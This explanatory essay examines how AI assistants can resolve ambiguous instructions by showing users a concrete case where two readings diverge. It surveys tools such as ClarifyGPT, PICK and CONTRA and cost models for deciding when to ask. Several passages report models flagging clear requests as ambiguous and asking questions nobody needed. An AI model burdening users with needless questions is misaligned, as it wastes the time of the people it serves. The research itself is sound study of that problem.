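# Should an AI Check Its Instructions by Showing Concrete Cases Where Two Readings Diverge?

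## What it means to check an instruction with a concrete case

People give AI assistants instructions in everyday language, which often has more than one plausible reading. Suppose someone gives an assistant access to their calendar and writes, "Cancel my meetings next week with people outside the company." On reading A, the assistant should cancel only the meetings where everyone else is an outsider. On reading B, it should cancel any meeting that includes an outsider. Most of the calendar doesn't reveal the ambiguity, because both readings cancel a meeting with one client alone and keep a meeting among colleagues. But on Tuesday the user meets two colleagues and a client, and reading A keeps that meeting while reading B cancels it.

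An assistant that has noticed this can show the user Tuesday's meeting and ask whether to cancel it. The assistant learns from the answer which reading to follow, so the user doesn't have to state a rule. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how it compares with other ways to handle an unclear instruction, most of which are simpler.

### Readings, candidates and separating cases

A *reading* is one interpretation of an instruction, detailed enough to settle what should happen in a given case. "Meetings with outsiders" is not yet a reading, since it doesn't settle what should happen on Tuesday. We can treat a reading as a function r that takes a case x and returns a result r(x). A *separating case* for readings A and B is any concrete situation x for which r_A(x) ≠ r_B(x). In the calendar example, the separating cases are exactly the mixed meetings, which include at least one outsider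 and at least one colleague besides the user. Under B, the AI cancels every meeting it would cancel under A, plus the mixed ones.

Whether an instruction is ambiguous therefore depends on what it applies to. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call a question ambiguous if it has several distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. By that definition, the calendar instruction is ambiguous only in weeks with a mixed meeting. If next week has none, A and B lead to the same cancellations, and asking the user to choose between them would waste their time. The question would be useful if the instruction applied every week, since a mixed meeting may come up later.

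A *candidate* is a program, formula, plan or draft that carries out one reading. Here it could be a calendar filter or a list of meetings to cancel. An assistant can run candidates and compare their outputs, which it cannot do with an unwritten interpretation. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK on this idea. It can be used to write regular expressions, which are formulas that define which strings of characters match. PICK has a language model write several expressions for one description, then computes strings that some of them match and others do not. The user sees only the strings and accepts or rejects each one, for example by deciding whether "/a/a" is a proper file path. PICK counts each decision for or against every candidate.

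*Labelling* covers both accepting or rejecting a result that is shown and giving the correct result for a case from scratch. These can take very different amounts of work. Labelling Tuesday's meeting takes one word. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a user, Alice, wants software to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. To label a new photo, she has to indicate the right treatment for each face in it, which is slow and easy to get wrong in a crowd scene.

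### What else the assistant could do

The assistant could pick a reading and act. Saparina and Lapata observe that language models often answer under one interpretation without acknowledging the others. This spares the user a question, but a wrong guess may create a lot of work later. If the assistant followed B and the user wanted A, a client and two colleagues have already received a cancellation notice, and the user has to notice the mistake, apologise and rebook. If it followed A and the user wanted B, nobody may notice the mistake until Tuesday.

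The assistant can also act on its guess and tell the user how it read the instruction, as in "I cancelled every meeting that includes someone from outside the company." *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making systems built from language models more reliable, illustrates this with the question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" If the person meant driving from Venice, California to Paris, Texas, a reply that mentions flying, Italy and France lets her see the mistake at once. This works well for a travel time because a wrong answer wastes a few seconds, but a cancellation is harder to undo. The calendar user also has to make an inference that the traveller does not, by comparing the stated rule with the week ahead and remembering that Tuesday's meeting includes a client.

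An *open question* is a clarifying question in general terms, without options or a concrete case, such as "What do you mean by meetings with people outside the company?" The user then has to write a definition. Many people would answer "clients and suppliers, mostly", which is true but doesn't help, because it is consistent with both A and B.

A *described choice* states the alternatives in words, as in "Should I cancel only meetings where everyone else is external, or any meeting with at least one external attendee?" Choosing is less work than composing an answer, and the reply cannot miss the point the way "clients and suppliers" does. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, a page of guidance for designers of AI products, recommends either asking a clarifying question or offering a set of probable options when a system is unsure what its user intends. The user still has to apply each rule to their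 own calendar. "Any meeting with at least one external attendee" is easy to read, and someone in a hurry can agree to it without thinking about what it would cancel on Tuesday.

With a separating case, the assistant does that part of the work by asking, "Tuesday's meeting is with two colleagues and a client. Should I cancel it?" The user only has to decide about a meeting they already know. Prasad and colleagues designed PICK on the same principle, that people generally find it easier to recognise a right result than to produce one. Stoica and colleagues propose something similar for programming. Someone asks for a program that counts the word "The" in a file and does not mention capital letters. If a model writes many programs for that request, some will probably match capitals strictly and others will not. Showing the person how the programs differ can make her realise that she has to specify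 this. A file containing one "The" and one "the" would be enough to show the difference, because the strict programs would return 1 and the others 2.

The user can answer with little effort only because the assistant has already done the harder work of finding a second reading and a case where the two lead to different results. Concrete cases also carry their own risk. The user may say "keep it" because Tuesday's client is important, and the assistant may mistake that for choosing reading A.

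Finally, the assistant can do the work both ways. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to return up to five interpretations in a single reply, each with its own answer. Given a film database and the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the target output is two database queries, one applying the budget to both genres and one only to thrillers. This spares the person a round of questions, but they have to read several answers and choose among them. The approach suits drafts and queries better than actions like cancelling meetings, where only one reading can be carried out. The calendar assistant could at most prepare two lists of cancellations and let the user pick. The user would then have to notice that the lists differ only on Tuesday, so the assistant might as well show them just Tuesday.

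### Ambiguous, incomplete or undecided

An instruction can have several readings for different reasons. The calendar instruction is *ambiguous* because "meetings with people outside the company" can mean meetings that consist only of such people or meetings that include them. It is also *underspecified* because the user didn't say whether the assistant should send the attendees an explanation or propose a new date. The Venice question is both ambiguous and underspecified, since "Venice" names two places and the traveller didn't mention a means of transport.

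Sometimes the person has not decided between the two readings. Perhaps the user was picturing three client calls when they wrote the instruction and never considered Tuesday. Then there is no fact about which reading they meant. Stoica and colleagues give the extreme example of a request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style, where the person might not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one. Prasad and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a regular expression that recognises the countries of "North America". The question of whether that includes the Caribbean has no canonical answer, and a developer may not have an answer until a particular island comes up.

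For this reason, the *intended reading* has to mean the reading that the person would endorse on seeing its consequences, and the person may not have one until someone asks. When asked about Tuesday, a user who had already settled on A reports that choice, while an undecided user makes the choice on the spot. Both give the assistant the same answer, but the undecided user could well have answered differently if the question had been different, so the choice of case and its wording matter more for that user.

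An instruction can be clear while the data it applies to is ambiguous. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an ambiguous task, where more than one task fits the instructions or examples, from a clear task with an ambiguous input. Its example of the latter is working out whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". On the calendar, an ambiguous input would be an attendee who appears only as "Sam". The assistant may know which rule to follow and still not know whether Sam works for the company. A separating case can't resolve that, so the assistant has to look Sam up or ask who Sam is.

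Tamkin and colleagues also show that examples do not always resolve ambiguity. In their test, a person or a model has to work out from labelled sentences which feature decides the label. If "The dog is in the meadow" is labelled X, then X might mean "contains an animal" or "contains an outdoor location", and more sentences about dogs in meadows would fit both readings. A labelled sentence about a bear in a museum would settle the question, because it contains an animal but no outdoor location. An example resolves the ambiguity only if the readings differ on it, and someone who volunteers an example to clarify an instruction may easily pick one on which they agree.

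A better model could make these checks rarer, but not unnecessary. People often fill in missing details from shared context instead of asking, as Stoica and colleagues point out, and an assistant that knows the user is closing the office to visitors next week has good reason to choose B. Developers are pushing models in this direction. In October 2026 OpenAI wrote, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that its models should go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive and understand human intentions and values. An earlier version of the same document included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the commentator thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. But Prasad and colleagues argue that as models improve, they will write better expressions for a request like "Regex for dates" and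 still be unable to determine which order of day and month the person wants. Nor can a model infer a decision that the user has not made.

### The claim

The case for asking in this way depends on two claims, that cases where the two readings diverge reveal misunderstandings other questions miss, and that people can answer them accurately without too much time or effort. Prasad and colleagues set similar requirements for involving people in checking a model's output. The involvement has to be "meaningful", because people who must judge something long and abstract tend to approve it without much thought, as they often do with security warnings. It also has to be "moderate", because even simple questions tire people when there are many, and tired people make mistakes. Microsoft likewise warns designers that such dialogues interrupt the user's flow.

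A case that is easy to label isn't always informative. A meeting with one client alone is very easy to label but doesn't help decide between A and B. Alice's crowd photo might distinguish dozens of candidate programs but be so tedious to label that she gets it wrong.

The argument for the first part is that when people answer a question in words, they consider only what they have already thought of or happen to think of while answering. A user who pictured client calls may readily approve "any meeting that includes an outsider" and then be dismayed when Tuesday's meeting disappears. If the assistant had shown them Tuesday's meeting, they would have seen the consequence before approving. They might even have said, "Keep it, just tell the client not to come", which fits neither A nor B and shows that there were more than two possible readings. PICK can end similarly, with the user rejecting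 so much that no candidate remains. This means either that none of the candidates fits or that the user's own judgements conflict.

Barnaby and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. They consider labelling concrete inputs cumbersome and error-prone when the inputs are large, and they built a tool, Socrates, that has users choose among described options instead. One of its questions is whether, given a table with several rows for the same user, the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Unlike a label on one example, the answer applies to every such table.

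The two methods are more similar than this suggests. For Alice, Socrates describes an imaginary photo of three people, giving each one's hair colour, expression and position, and asks which of them should stay unblurred. This is a separating case without an actual image. The calendar assistant could similarly ask, "If a meeting includes both colleagues and outsiders, should I cancel it?", which describes the problematic situation without naming a day. Perhaps finding the second reading is most of the task, and any of these wordings would serve after that. The first part of the claim is therefore hard to test fairly, because comparing a separating case with a silent guess mostly measures the value of having noticed the ambiguity. An experiment that isolates the effect of the concrete case has to keep the readings fixed and change only the form of the question.

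Most of the ideas and evidence come from three fields. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a program selects the cases for people to label so that it learns as much as possible from each label. Programming tools based on active learning have long asked users about inputs on which candidate programs disagree. Requirements engineering is the study of how the builders of a system find out what it should do, for instance when a developer questions a product manager about a confusing requirements document and the manager rewrites it. Research on clarifying questions, which developed around search engines, question answering and dialogue systems, examines when a system should ask its user a question and what it should ask.

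## Finding a second plausible reading

The calendar assistant can ask about Tuesday's meeting only if it has noticed that the instruction has two readings, and nothing in the instruction points to the second one. Someone who reads "meetings with people outside the company" and pictures client calls has no reason to look for another meaning. In the lecture slides *Requirements Engineering*, Berry (2007) warns analysts about a reader who understands one interpretation and "thinks that it is the only one". Rereading the instruction is unlikely to help, because the reader will probably understand it the same way again.

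### Asking several readers

Berry credits the idea to Don Gause and Jerry Weinberg, who also proposed a test for it, the *ambiguity poll*. Several people independently read the same requirement and answer a concrete question about it, usually with a number. If the numbers are far apart, the readers probably understood the requirement differently. *Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014), a chapter from Gause and Weinberg's book on requirements, reports that they gave about a thousand people one minute to design "a transportation device" and then asked what it would cost to manufacture. The estimates ran from $10 to $1.5 billion. When they gave people exact instructions for drawing one pencil line, down to the grade of the pencil, the lines hardly differed.

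They also used the poll on a real project. A maker of electrical components was considering an automated system for catalogue requests, and its president had heard that the cost would be anything from "moderately inexpensive" to "moderately expensive". Fourteen qualified people each wrote down an estimate, and the estimates ranged from $15,000 to $3 million. The president halted the feasibility study until someone could supply a clearer requirement.

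The poll could reveal an ambiguity even if all fourteen readers thought the requirement was clear. But a wide spread in their estimates doesn't show what they disagree about, and some of it may come from people being bad at estimating costs. The answer to the question also has to depend on how the reader interprets the unclear part. If three colleagues read the calendar instruction and say how many meetings they would cancel, one might say six and the others seven, and comparing their lists would show that they disagree about Tuesday. Asking how long the cancelling would take wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

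An assistant has no colleagues to poll, so it needs another way to find a second reading. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, simulated readers with different amounts of knowledge. A language model picked out doubtful terms in two American transport specifications and wrote a question about each. If the specification didn't answer the question, their software looked it up in three collections of Wikipedia articles, which stood for a novice, an intermediate and an expert reader. It flagged the requirement if the passages from the three collections differed too much. With the best of four models, precision (the share of flags that were right) and recall (the share of real cases the software caught) were both about 0.75, averaged over ambiguous and unambiguous requirements. The software missed a requirement to "detect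 data submission errors" because all three collections returned vague passages, which were similar enough for it to treat them as agreeing.

### Sampling several programs

A simpler substitute is to have one model write many programs for the same request, then run them and see whether they behave differently. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built an early tool of this kind. One of their example requests is "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't give the direction. ClarifyGPT would handle it as follows:

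1. A language model writes some inputs for the function, with instructions to include difficult and unusual ones.
2. A simple program produces many more by altering these according to their type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and drops, repeats or changes an item in a list. This is much faster than having the model write them all.
3. The model writes several programs for the request, with its randomness set high enough that they vary.
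4. ClarifyGPT runs every program on the inputs and groups together those whose outputs match. Given [3, 1, 2], some programs might return [1, 2, 3] and others [3, 2, 1].
5. If all the programs fall into one group, ClarifyGPT treats the request as clear and returns one of them. Otherwise it takes one program from each group and has the model analyse why they differ and write clarifying questions.
6. It adds the questions and the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

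By the fourth step, ClarifyGPT has a separating case, the list [3, 1, 2], but the user never sees it. They get a question in words, such as "Should the sorting be in ascending or descending order?"

Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with ten participants on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. It flagged 140 of 427 problems as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. With the participants' answers, the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. However, the participants learned what each program should do from its test cases, which included the expected outputs, and had no intentions of their own. The result therefore shows that answers help when the person answering already knows what is wanted.

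### When every sample agrees

ClarifyGPT assumes, as Mu and colleagues state, that a model given an unclear request will write programs that behave differently from one another. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption and found that it often fails. In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and strings. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the exercise's tests show that its author wanted the largest whole number. Because the programs all behaved the same way, a tool like ClarifyGPT would have returned a wrong program without asking a question.

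*Collapse* occurs when repeated samples all follow the same reading, so comparing them reveals no ambiguity. It is harmless if the model has settled on the intended reading. Richter and Papadakis counted it as harmful when all the samples behaved identically and none passed the tests. They drew ten programs per task from each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. On the original benchmarks, harmful collapse affected about 3% of tasks in HumanEval (handwritten Python problems), 10 to 16% in MBPP and 18 to 32% in LiveCodeBench (competition problems). Researchers generally assume these benchmarks are well specified.

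They then used versions of the tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On MBPP, harmful collapse rose to between 23% and 55%, depending on the model and the kind of defect. On HumanEval it rose by a factor of 1.07 to 3.67, and on LiveCodeBench it barely changed. The samples disagreed more on average than on the original tasks, so disagreement carries some information. But for between half and three quarters of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs still behaved identically.

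A program can fail its tests because the problem is hard rather than misread, and Richter and Papadakis attribute the high LiveCodeBench rate partly to difficulty. The MBPP comparison is better evidence about ambiguity because the exercises stayed the same and only their descriptions got worse.

They also simulated conversations in which the assistant does ask. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs and the questions, and a language model that knew the intended program simulated the user's answers. The conversation continued until all the samples agreed.

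| Altered benchmark | Harmful collapse before any question | After one question | At the end | Tasks solved, before and after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% | 36.4% → 51.3% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% | 32.7% → 51.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 49.7% | 76.5% | 86.2% | 11.2% → 13.8% |
| HumanEval | 11.0% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 71.4% → 82.9% |
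| LiveCodeBench | 31.9% | 48.4% | 73.6% | 25.2% → 26.4% |

Harmful collapse and the number of solved tasks both went up because an answer makes the samples more alike, and some tasks settle on the right program while others settle on a wrong one. By the end of the conversation every task has settled, so the last two figures in each row add up to 100%. The rise in harmful collapse means that the tool ran out of disagreements to ask about while many of its programs were still wrong, not that asking made the programs worse. One reason, according to Richter and Papadakis, is that if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an edge case, the question will be about the edge case and leave the more basic misunderstanding uncorrected.

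In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 for a request to delete "repeating" connections from a graph. This could mean removing every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy of each. All 20 programs followed the second reading, even though the request included an example that supported the first. When samples do disagree, the clarifying questions can still fail to address the disagreement. On another task, a version of ClarifyGPT that answered its own questions from that task's example asked five questions. Four had nothing to do with how the programs differed, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive.

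The obvious remedy is to draw more samples. If a second reading appears in a fraction ε of a model's programs, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. Ten samples will all miss a reading that appears in one program out of ten about 35% of the time. A 95% chance of catching a reading that appears in one program out of a hundred requires about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing this many for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with about $13 for ten samples each. Going from 10 to 25 samples reduced GPT-4.1-mini's harmful collapse on the original MBPP tasks from 11.1% to 8.5%. More randomness also helped slightly, but neither change helps find a reading that the model never produces.

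Disagreement between models is apparently a poor sign of ambiguity, because most of it reflects differences in skill. Sampling from several models does seem closer to Gause and Weinberg's poll than sampling from one, since fourteen people bring different experience to a requirement and ten samples from one model do not. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of programs gave different test results. For ambiguous requirements in one set of tasks, 24 to 31% of pairs differed when both programs came from the same model, excluding the weakest model. With the programs of five models pooled, 57% of pairs differed, but so did 51% of pairs for the clear versions of the same tasks.

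### Translating a requirement into logic

Repeated sampling did expose disagreement in one recent study. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into a logical formula five times. They used a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values can satisfy a formula, to compare the translations. Two translations disagree when one allows a state of the machine that the other forbids. The solver then returns such a state, which is a separating case.

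Twelve of the 64 requirements (18.8%) produced translations that disagreed. For example, two rules about detecting air covered flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on which rule applies at exactly 200. Another requirement gave a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C, and the translations differed on whether it included the endpoints. Hall and Eiers also report that only 44.0% of all pairs of translations agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the 18.8% figure. If the other 52 requirements each had five matching translations, those alone would put agreement above 80%.

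A solver considers every possible state, whereas a tool like ClarifyGPT, which runs programs on a list of test inputs, will miss a difference at exactly 200 unless 200 is on the list. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmarks' own test inputs with a thousand generated ones, harmful collapse rose slightly on most of the altered benchmarks because the generated inputs were worse at distinguishing programs.

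The study doesn't contradict their findings, though. They too saw disagreement on many tasks, and nobody has established how many of the 52 requirements that produced no disagreement are unambiguous. Hall and Eiers then had the model rewrite the other twelve requirements, using the solver's states as hints, until all its translations matched. This carries the risk that Richter and Papadakis describe. A person is meant to review the new wording afterwards, but matching translations only show that the model now reads the text one way. Asking an engineer what the machine should do at 200 mL/min would have been safer.

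### Naming the open point first

The other approach is to look for the ambiguity directly, but asking for a second interpretation isn't reliable. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B for two interpretations of a request to show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots. It gave two sentences with the same meaning. When they inserted a meaningless placeholder before "pilots", it produced both readings, one with all pilots and one with only the Spanish-speaking ones, so it evidently could express the second reading but hadn't when first asked. This is a single example from an older model, but it shows why an assistant should check that its two interpretations differ.

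Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, builds in that check. A model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point and proposes an input on which they should disagree. The software runs both programs and keeps the input only if the results differ. If they don't, the model tries again. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, one open point is what to do with a negative radius. Given a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51, so the software keeps that input. It would reject a radius of 3.5, because both programs return the same volume. The person then chooses between the two results, and Mitsui's method keeps the choice as a lasting check on later code.

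Running the programs matters because a model can identify the right ambiguity and still propose an input that doesn't reveal it. One of Mitsui's tasks asks for the smallest number in a list without saying whether the function may reorder the list. The model may suggest comparing the answers for [3, 1, 2], but the answer is 1 either way. The difference shows up only if someone inspects the list afterwards.

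Mitsui tested the method on 40 small Python tasks. Each task deliberately leaves one point open and has two reference programs that resolve it differently, so running both on a proposed input shows whether it separates the two readings. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each produced a separating input for 37 tasks. Listing the open points and suggesting inputs, without building programs, had already succeeded on 31 tasks for one model and 36 for the other, so building programs added six tasks for the first model and one for the second.

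Running two programs on an input can confirm that they differ, but not that they differ only on the point the assistant wants to ask about. In one task, the open point was whether to count digits from zero or from one, but the input distinguished the reference programs only because one of them had an unrelated bug. Excluding such cases and a few inputs that failed for other reasons left usable inputs that identified the intended decision for 34 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 (85%) and 36 with GPT-5.5 (90%).

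Ordinary testing was much worse at reaching these points. Three models wrote 600 test suites for the same tasks, and 42.7% contained no test that separated the two readings, so passing one of those suites would not show which reading a program followed. Reviewing finished work was even less effective. When Mitsui showed a model the request, the tests and the program and asked where the program might depart from what the user wanted, only 4 of 30 reviews mentioned the open point.

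This is a small study by a single independent researcher, and its benchmark probably favours the method. A language model drafted the tasks, so the open points are likely to be ones a language model can recognise. Each task has only one deliberate ambiguity, in a short function, and no people took part. Mitsui also didn't run ClarifyGPT on the same tasks, so the success rates don't show how much better construction is than sampling. Construction still has a clear advantage in principle, because sampling depends on the second reading turning up by chance, whereas an assistant that has named an open point can build the second reading on purpose. In the calendar example, it could note that the instruction doesn't settle whether to cancel mixed meetings, write one filter that cancels them and one that keeps them, and run both on next week.

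### Ambiguity that isn't there

A model that looks for points a request leaves open will usually find some. When Mitsui asked for a review of the request alone, all 30 reviews included the intended point, but they listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the intended one. The others weren't necessarily mistakes, since even a short request leaves many things unsaid. But a user who wants the volume of a sphere won't want to answer seven questions about it.

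Yang and colleagues measured how often models call clear requirements ambiguous. They took 1,304 programming tasks, wrote four ambiguous versions of each, and asked five models whether each requirement was ambiguous. Most of the models had a precision of around 50%. Because the test pairs each ambiguous version with its clear original, a model that always answered "ambiguous" would also score 50%. Claude 3.5 came close to doing that on some sets, where it flagged every ambiguous requirement and, judging by its precision, nearly all the clear ones. Precision would be worse in everyday use: if one instruction in ten were ambiguous, about 10% of such a model's flags would be correct.

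The models also often failed to identify what was ambiguous. On one set of requirements with ambiguous grammar, 73.2% of Claude 3.5's answers stated that there was an ambiguity but failed to locate it. An assistant needs to locate the ambiguity to build a case where the two readings diverge.

These figures probably overstate the problem for current assistants. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and asking a model directly whether something is ambiguous encourages it to say yes. Some of the "clear" requirements may also have been less clear than intended, because Yang and colleagues had removed their worked examples. But comparing programs doesn't eliminate false alarms. In the same study, pairs of GPT-4's programs gave different test results 14% of the time on one set of clear requirements, so ClarifyGPT's procedure would sometimes have asked about differences that were only bugs.

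Building and running two programs removes some invented ambiguities. Nair and Anish report a false alarm about a requirement that data be available "as soon as it is cached", for which the model generated a question about whether the cache was a buffer, temporary storage or a layer of the system. If every version delivers the same data at the same moment for every input, the assistant can drop the question.

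An implausible reading can easily pass this check. While building the benchmark, Mitsui rejected ten draft tasks as contrived, including one in which joining the items of an empty tuple was supposed to return 1. Programs for the two readings would give different results, but no programmer would want the second. The calendar assistant could likewise read "outside the company" as including colleagues who work from home, and it would find many meetings where that reading changes the result. Some systems, such as CONTRA, filter their questions before asking them, but running the filters on the calendar won't reveal that nobody uses the phrase that way.

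## Deciding whether the question is worth asking

An assistant that has found two plausible readings, and a case where they diverge, may still do better to guess. Answering takes the user's time, users sometimes answer wrongly, and some mistakes are too small to matter. The assistant should ask when it expects the question to prevent more trouble than it causes.

### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

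The calendar example, with invented figures, shows how the rule works. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to reading A, which cancels only meetings where everyone else is an outsider, and 0.3 to reading B, which cancels any meeting that includes an outsider. Following the wrong reading wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, and answering a question about Tuesday's meeting takes 1 minute.

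If the assistant guesses, it should choose A. It will be wrong 30% of the time, so it will lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. If it asks, and the user's answers are right 90% of the time, it will be wrong 10% of the time and lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes on average. The question takes another minute, for a total of 3 minutes, so asking is better.

Suppose that answers are right only 64% of the time, a figure whose source is discussed in "Putting the case to the person". Of 1,000 users who give this instruction, 300 want B, and 192 of those answer B. But 252 of the 700 who want A also answer B. Only 192 of the 444 people who answer B, or 43%, want it. Reading A is still more likely, so the assistant should follow A whatever the user answers. Asking therefore only adds to the average time lost, which rises to 7 minutes. Following the answers would raise it further, to 8.2 minutes. The assistant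 shouldn't ask at all, since a user who says "cancel it" and then finds the meeting still in the calendar has good reason to be annoyed.

Asking is also a waste when mistakes waste little time. If the wrong reading wastes only 2 minutes, guessing wastes 0.6 minutes on average, while asking takes an average of 1.2 minutes even if 90% of the answers are right.

| Cost of a mistake | Answers that are right | Average cost of guessing | Average cost of asking |
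|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 90% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 64% | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 90% | 0.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

More generally, let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, q the probability that the user's answer is right, L the minutes lost to a mistake and c the minutes spent asking. With two readings, asking saves an expected L(q − p) minutes if q is greater than p, and nothing otherwise. The assistant should ask if L(q − p) > c. With p = 0.7, q = 0.9 and c = 1, the question is worth asking if a mistake would waste more than 5 minutes. If a mistake would waste 20 minutes, the question is worth asking when the assistant is less than 85% sure of its guess.

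The formula assumes that both mistakes are equally bad, which is rarely true. If a wrong cancellation wasted an hour and a wrongly kept meeting wasted 5 minutes, keeping the meeting would waste 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes on average. Even a perfectly reliable answer would then save only half a minute after subtracting the time lost to asking. When the default is safe and wastes little time if it's wrong, an assistant can often follow it and tell the user what it did.

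### Ambiguous requests that need no question

One reading of an ambiguous request may be much more likely than the rest. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the example of "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but typically doesn't. They tested how much clarification helped GPT-3 answer ambiguous questions. When they gave every interpretation equal weight, clarification raised the model's score from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they made common interpretations come up more often, which is more realistic, the score was 51.8% without clarification and 61.8% with it. The gain fell from 18 points to 10 because the model's first guess was right more often.

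The assistant also has to be able to use the answer. In the same experiments, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy at choosing between two translations from 50% to 86%, but a small LLaMA-2 model did slightly worse with it than without. Zhang and Choi separate uncertainty about what the user means, which a question can reduce, from a lack of knowledge or skill, which it can't. The models they tested are long out of date, but this distinction still holds. Zhang and Choi also note that users differ in how much they value speed over care, so a question can be worth asking one person and not another.

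Estimating p is harder than using it. Zhang and Choi's method simulates several conversations with the user and measures how much the simulated intentions vary. In four of six settings, it did better than the other methods they compared. But if the model's samples nearly all reflect one reading, the assistant will conclude that p is close to 1 and won't ask.

Asking poorly chosen questions can be worse than asking none. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) had a model identify which item in a shop a customer meant. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and each question deducted 0.1. Answering wrongly instead of rightly therefore lowered the score by 20 times as much as asking a question, the same ratio as in the first calendar calculation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with no training for the task, asked questions in 51.9% of the cases where none was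 needed and failed to ask in 73.9% of the cases where one was. It averaged 0.486 points, compared with 0.584 for a policy of never asking. Most of its "questions" were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else. The prompt hadn't told the model that it had to identify the item, so the result is better evidence of its default habits than of its ability.

After Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a small component to choose between asking and answering, the average rose to 0.940. More than 99% of the component's decisions followed one rule, to ask as long as more than one item remained possible. That rule makes sense in their setting, where a scripted customer always answers correctly. With real customers, q would be lower, and a component following the rule would sometimes ask too much.

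### Filtering questions with CONTRA

*Selective clarification* means asking only when the assistant needs the user's input. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for programming requests. A model first collects many possible questions, and the method discards those that don't matter or that the request already answers.

The first step is *question discovery*, which runs in rounds. In each round, the model looks for questions twice, once with the list of questions found so far and once with only the request. It then removes duplicates and merges questions that overlap. Discovery stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new or the software reaches a limit. For each remaining question, the model writes two plausible answers as additions to the request that differ only on the point in question. For a request to sort a list, one question might be which order to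 use, with "ascending" and "descending" as the answers.

Each question then has to pass two checks on its meaning. It passes the *relevance* check if it concerns something the program has to do and its two answers would require different behaviour. It passes the *resolution* check if the request doesn't already answer it. To reject a question on this second ground, the model has to cite words in the request that support one answer and rule out the other, so it can't dismiss a question merely because one answer seems more natural.

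The third check, *behavioural verification*, runs programs. The model writes three programs for each of the two answers and at least seven inputs that are valid under both. In CONTRA, a result for an input is stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer return it. The question passes if, on at least one input, both answers have stable results and those results differ. In the sorting example, the question would pass if all three "ascending" programs turned [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] and two "descending" programs returned [3, 2, 1], even if the third crashed.

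Unlike ClarifyGPT, CONTRA won't flag a single bug as an ambiguity, because two of the three programs would need to have the same bug to produce a stable result. The test can still miss real differences because the chosen inputs may not reveal them, and Fang and colleagues note that failing it doesn't prove the two answers equivalent.

Finally, in *adaptive selection*, the model uses the user's earlier answers to choose the next question or stop. If the user has said that the list contains only names, a question about sorting negative numbers is no longer useful. By this point CONTRA has a separating case for every question, but it asks the user the question in words rather than showing the case.

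Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 fully specified ones, with a limit of five questions per task. The benchmark lists the questions an assistant should ask about each task. Precision is the share of the assistant's questions that match a listed question it hasn't already covered. Recall is the share of listed questions that it asks, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A useful question that isn't on the list counts as unnecessary. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

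| Method | How it decides to ask | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The model either asks or writes code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | A second agent reviews the model's choice | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | Sampled programs behave differently | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
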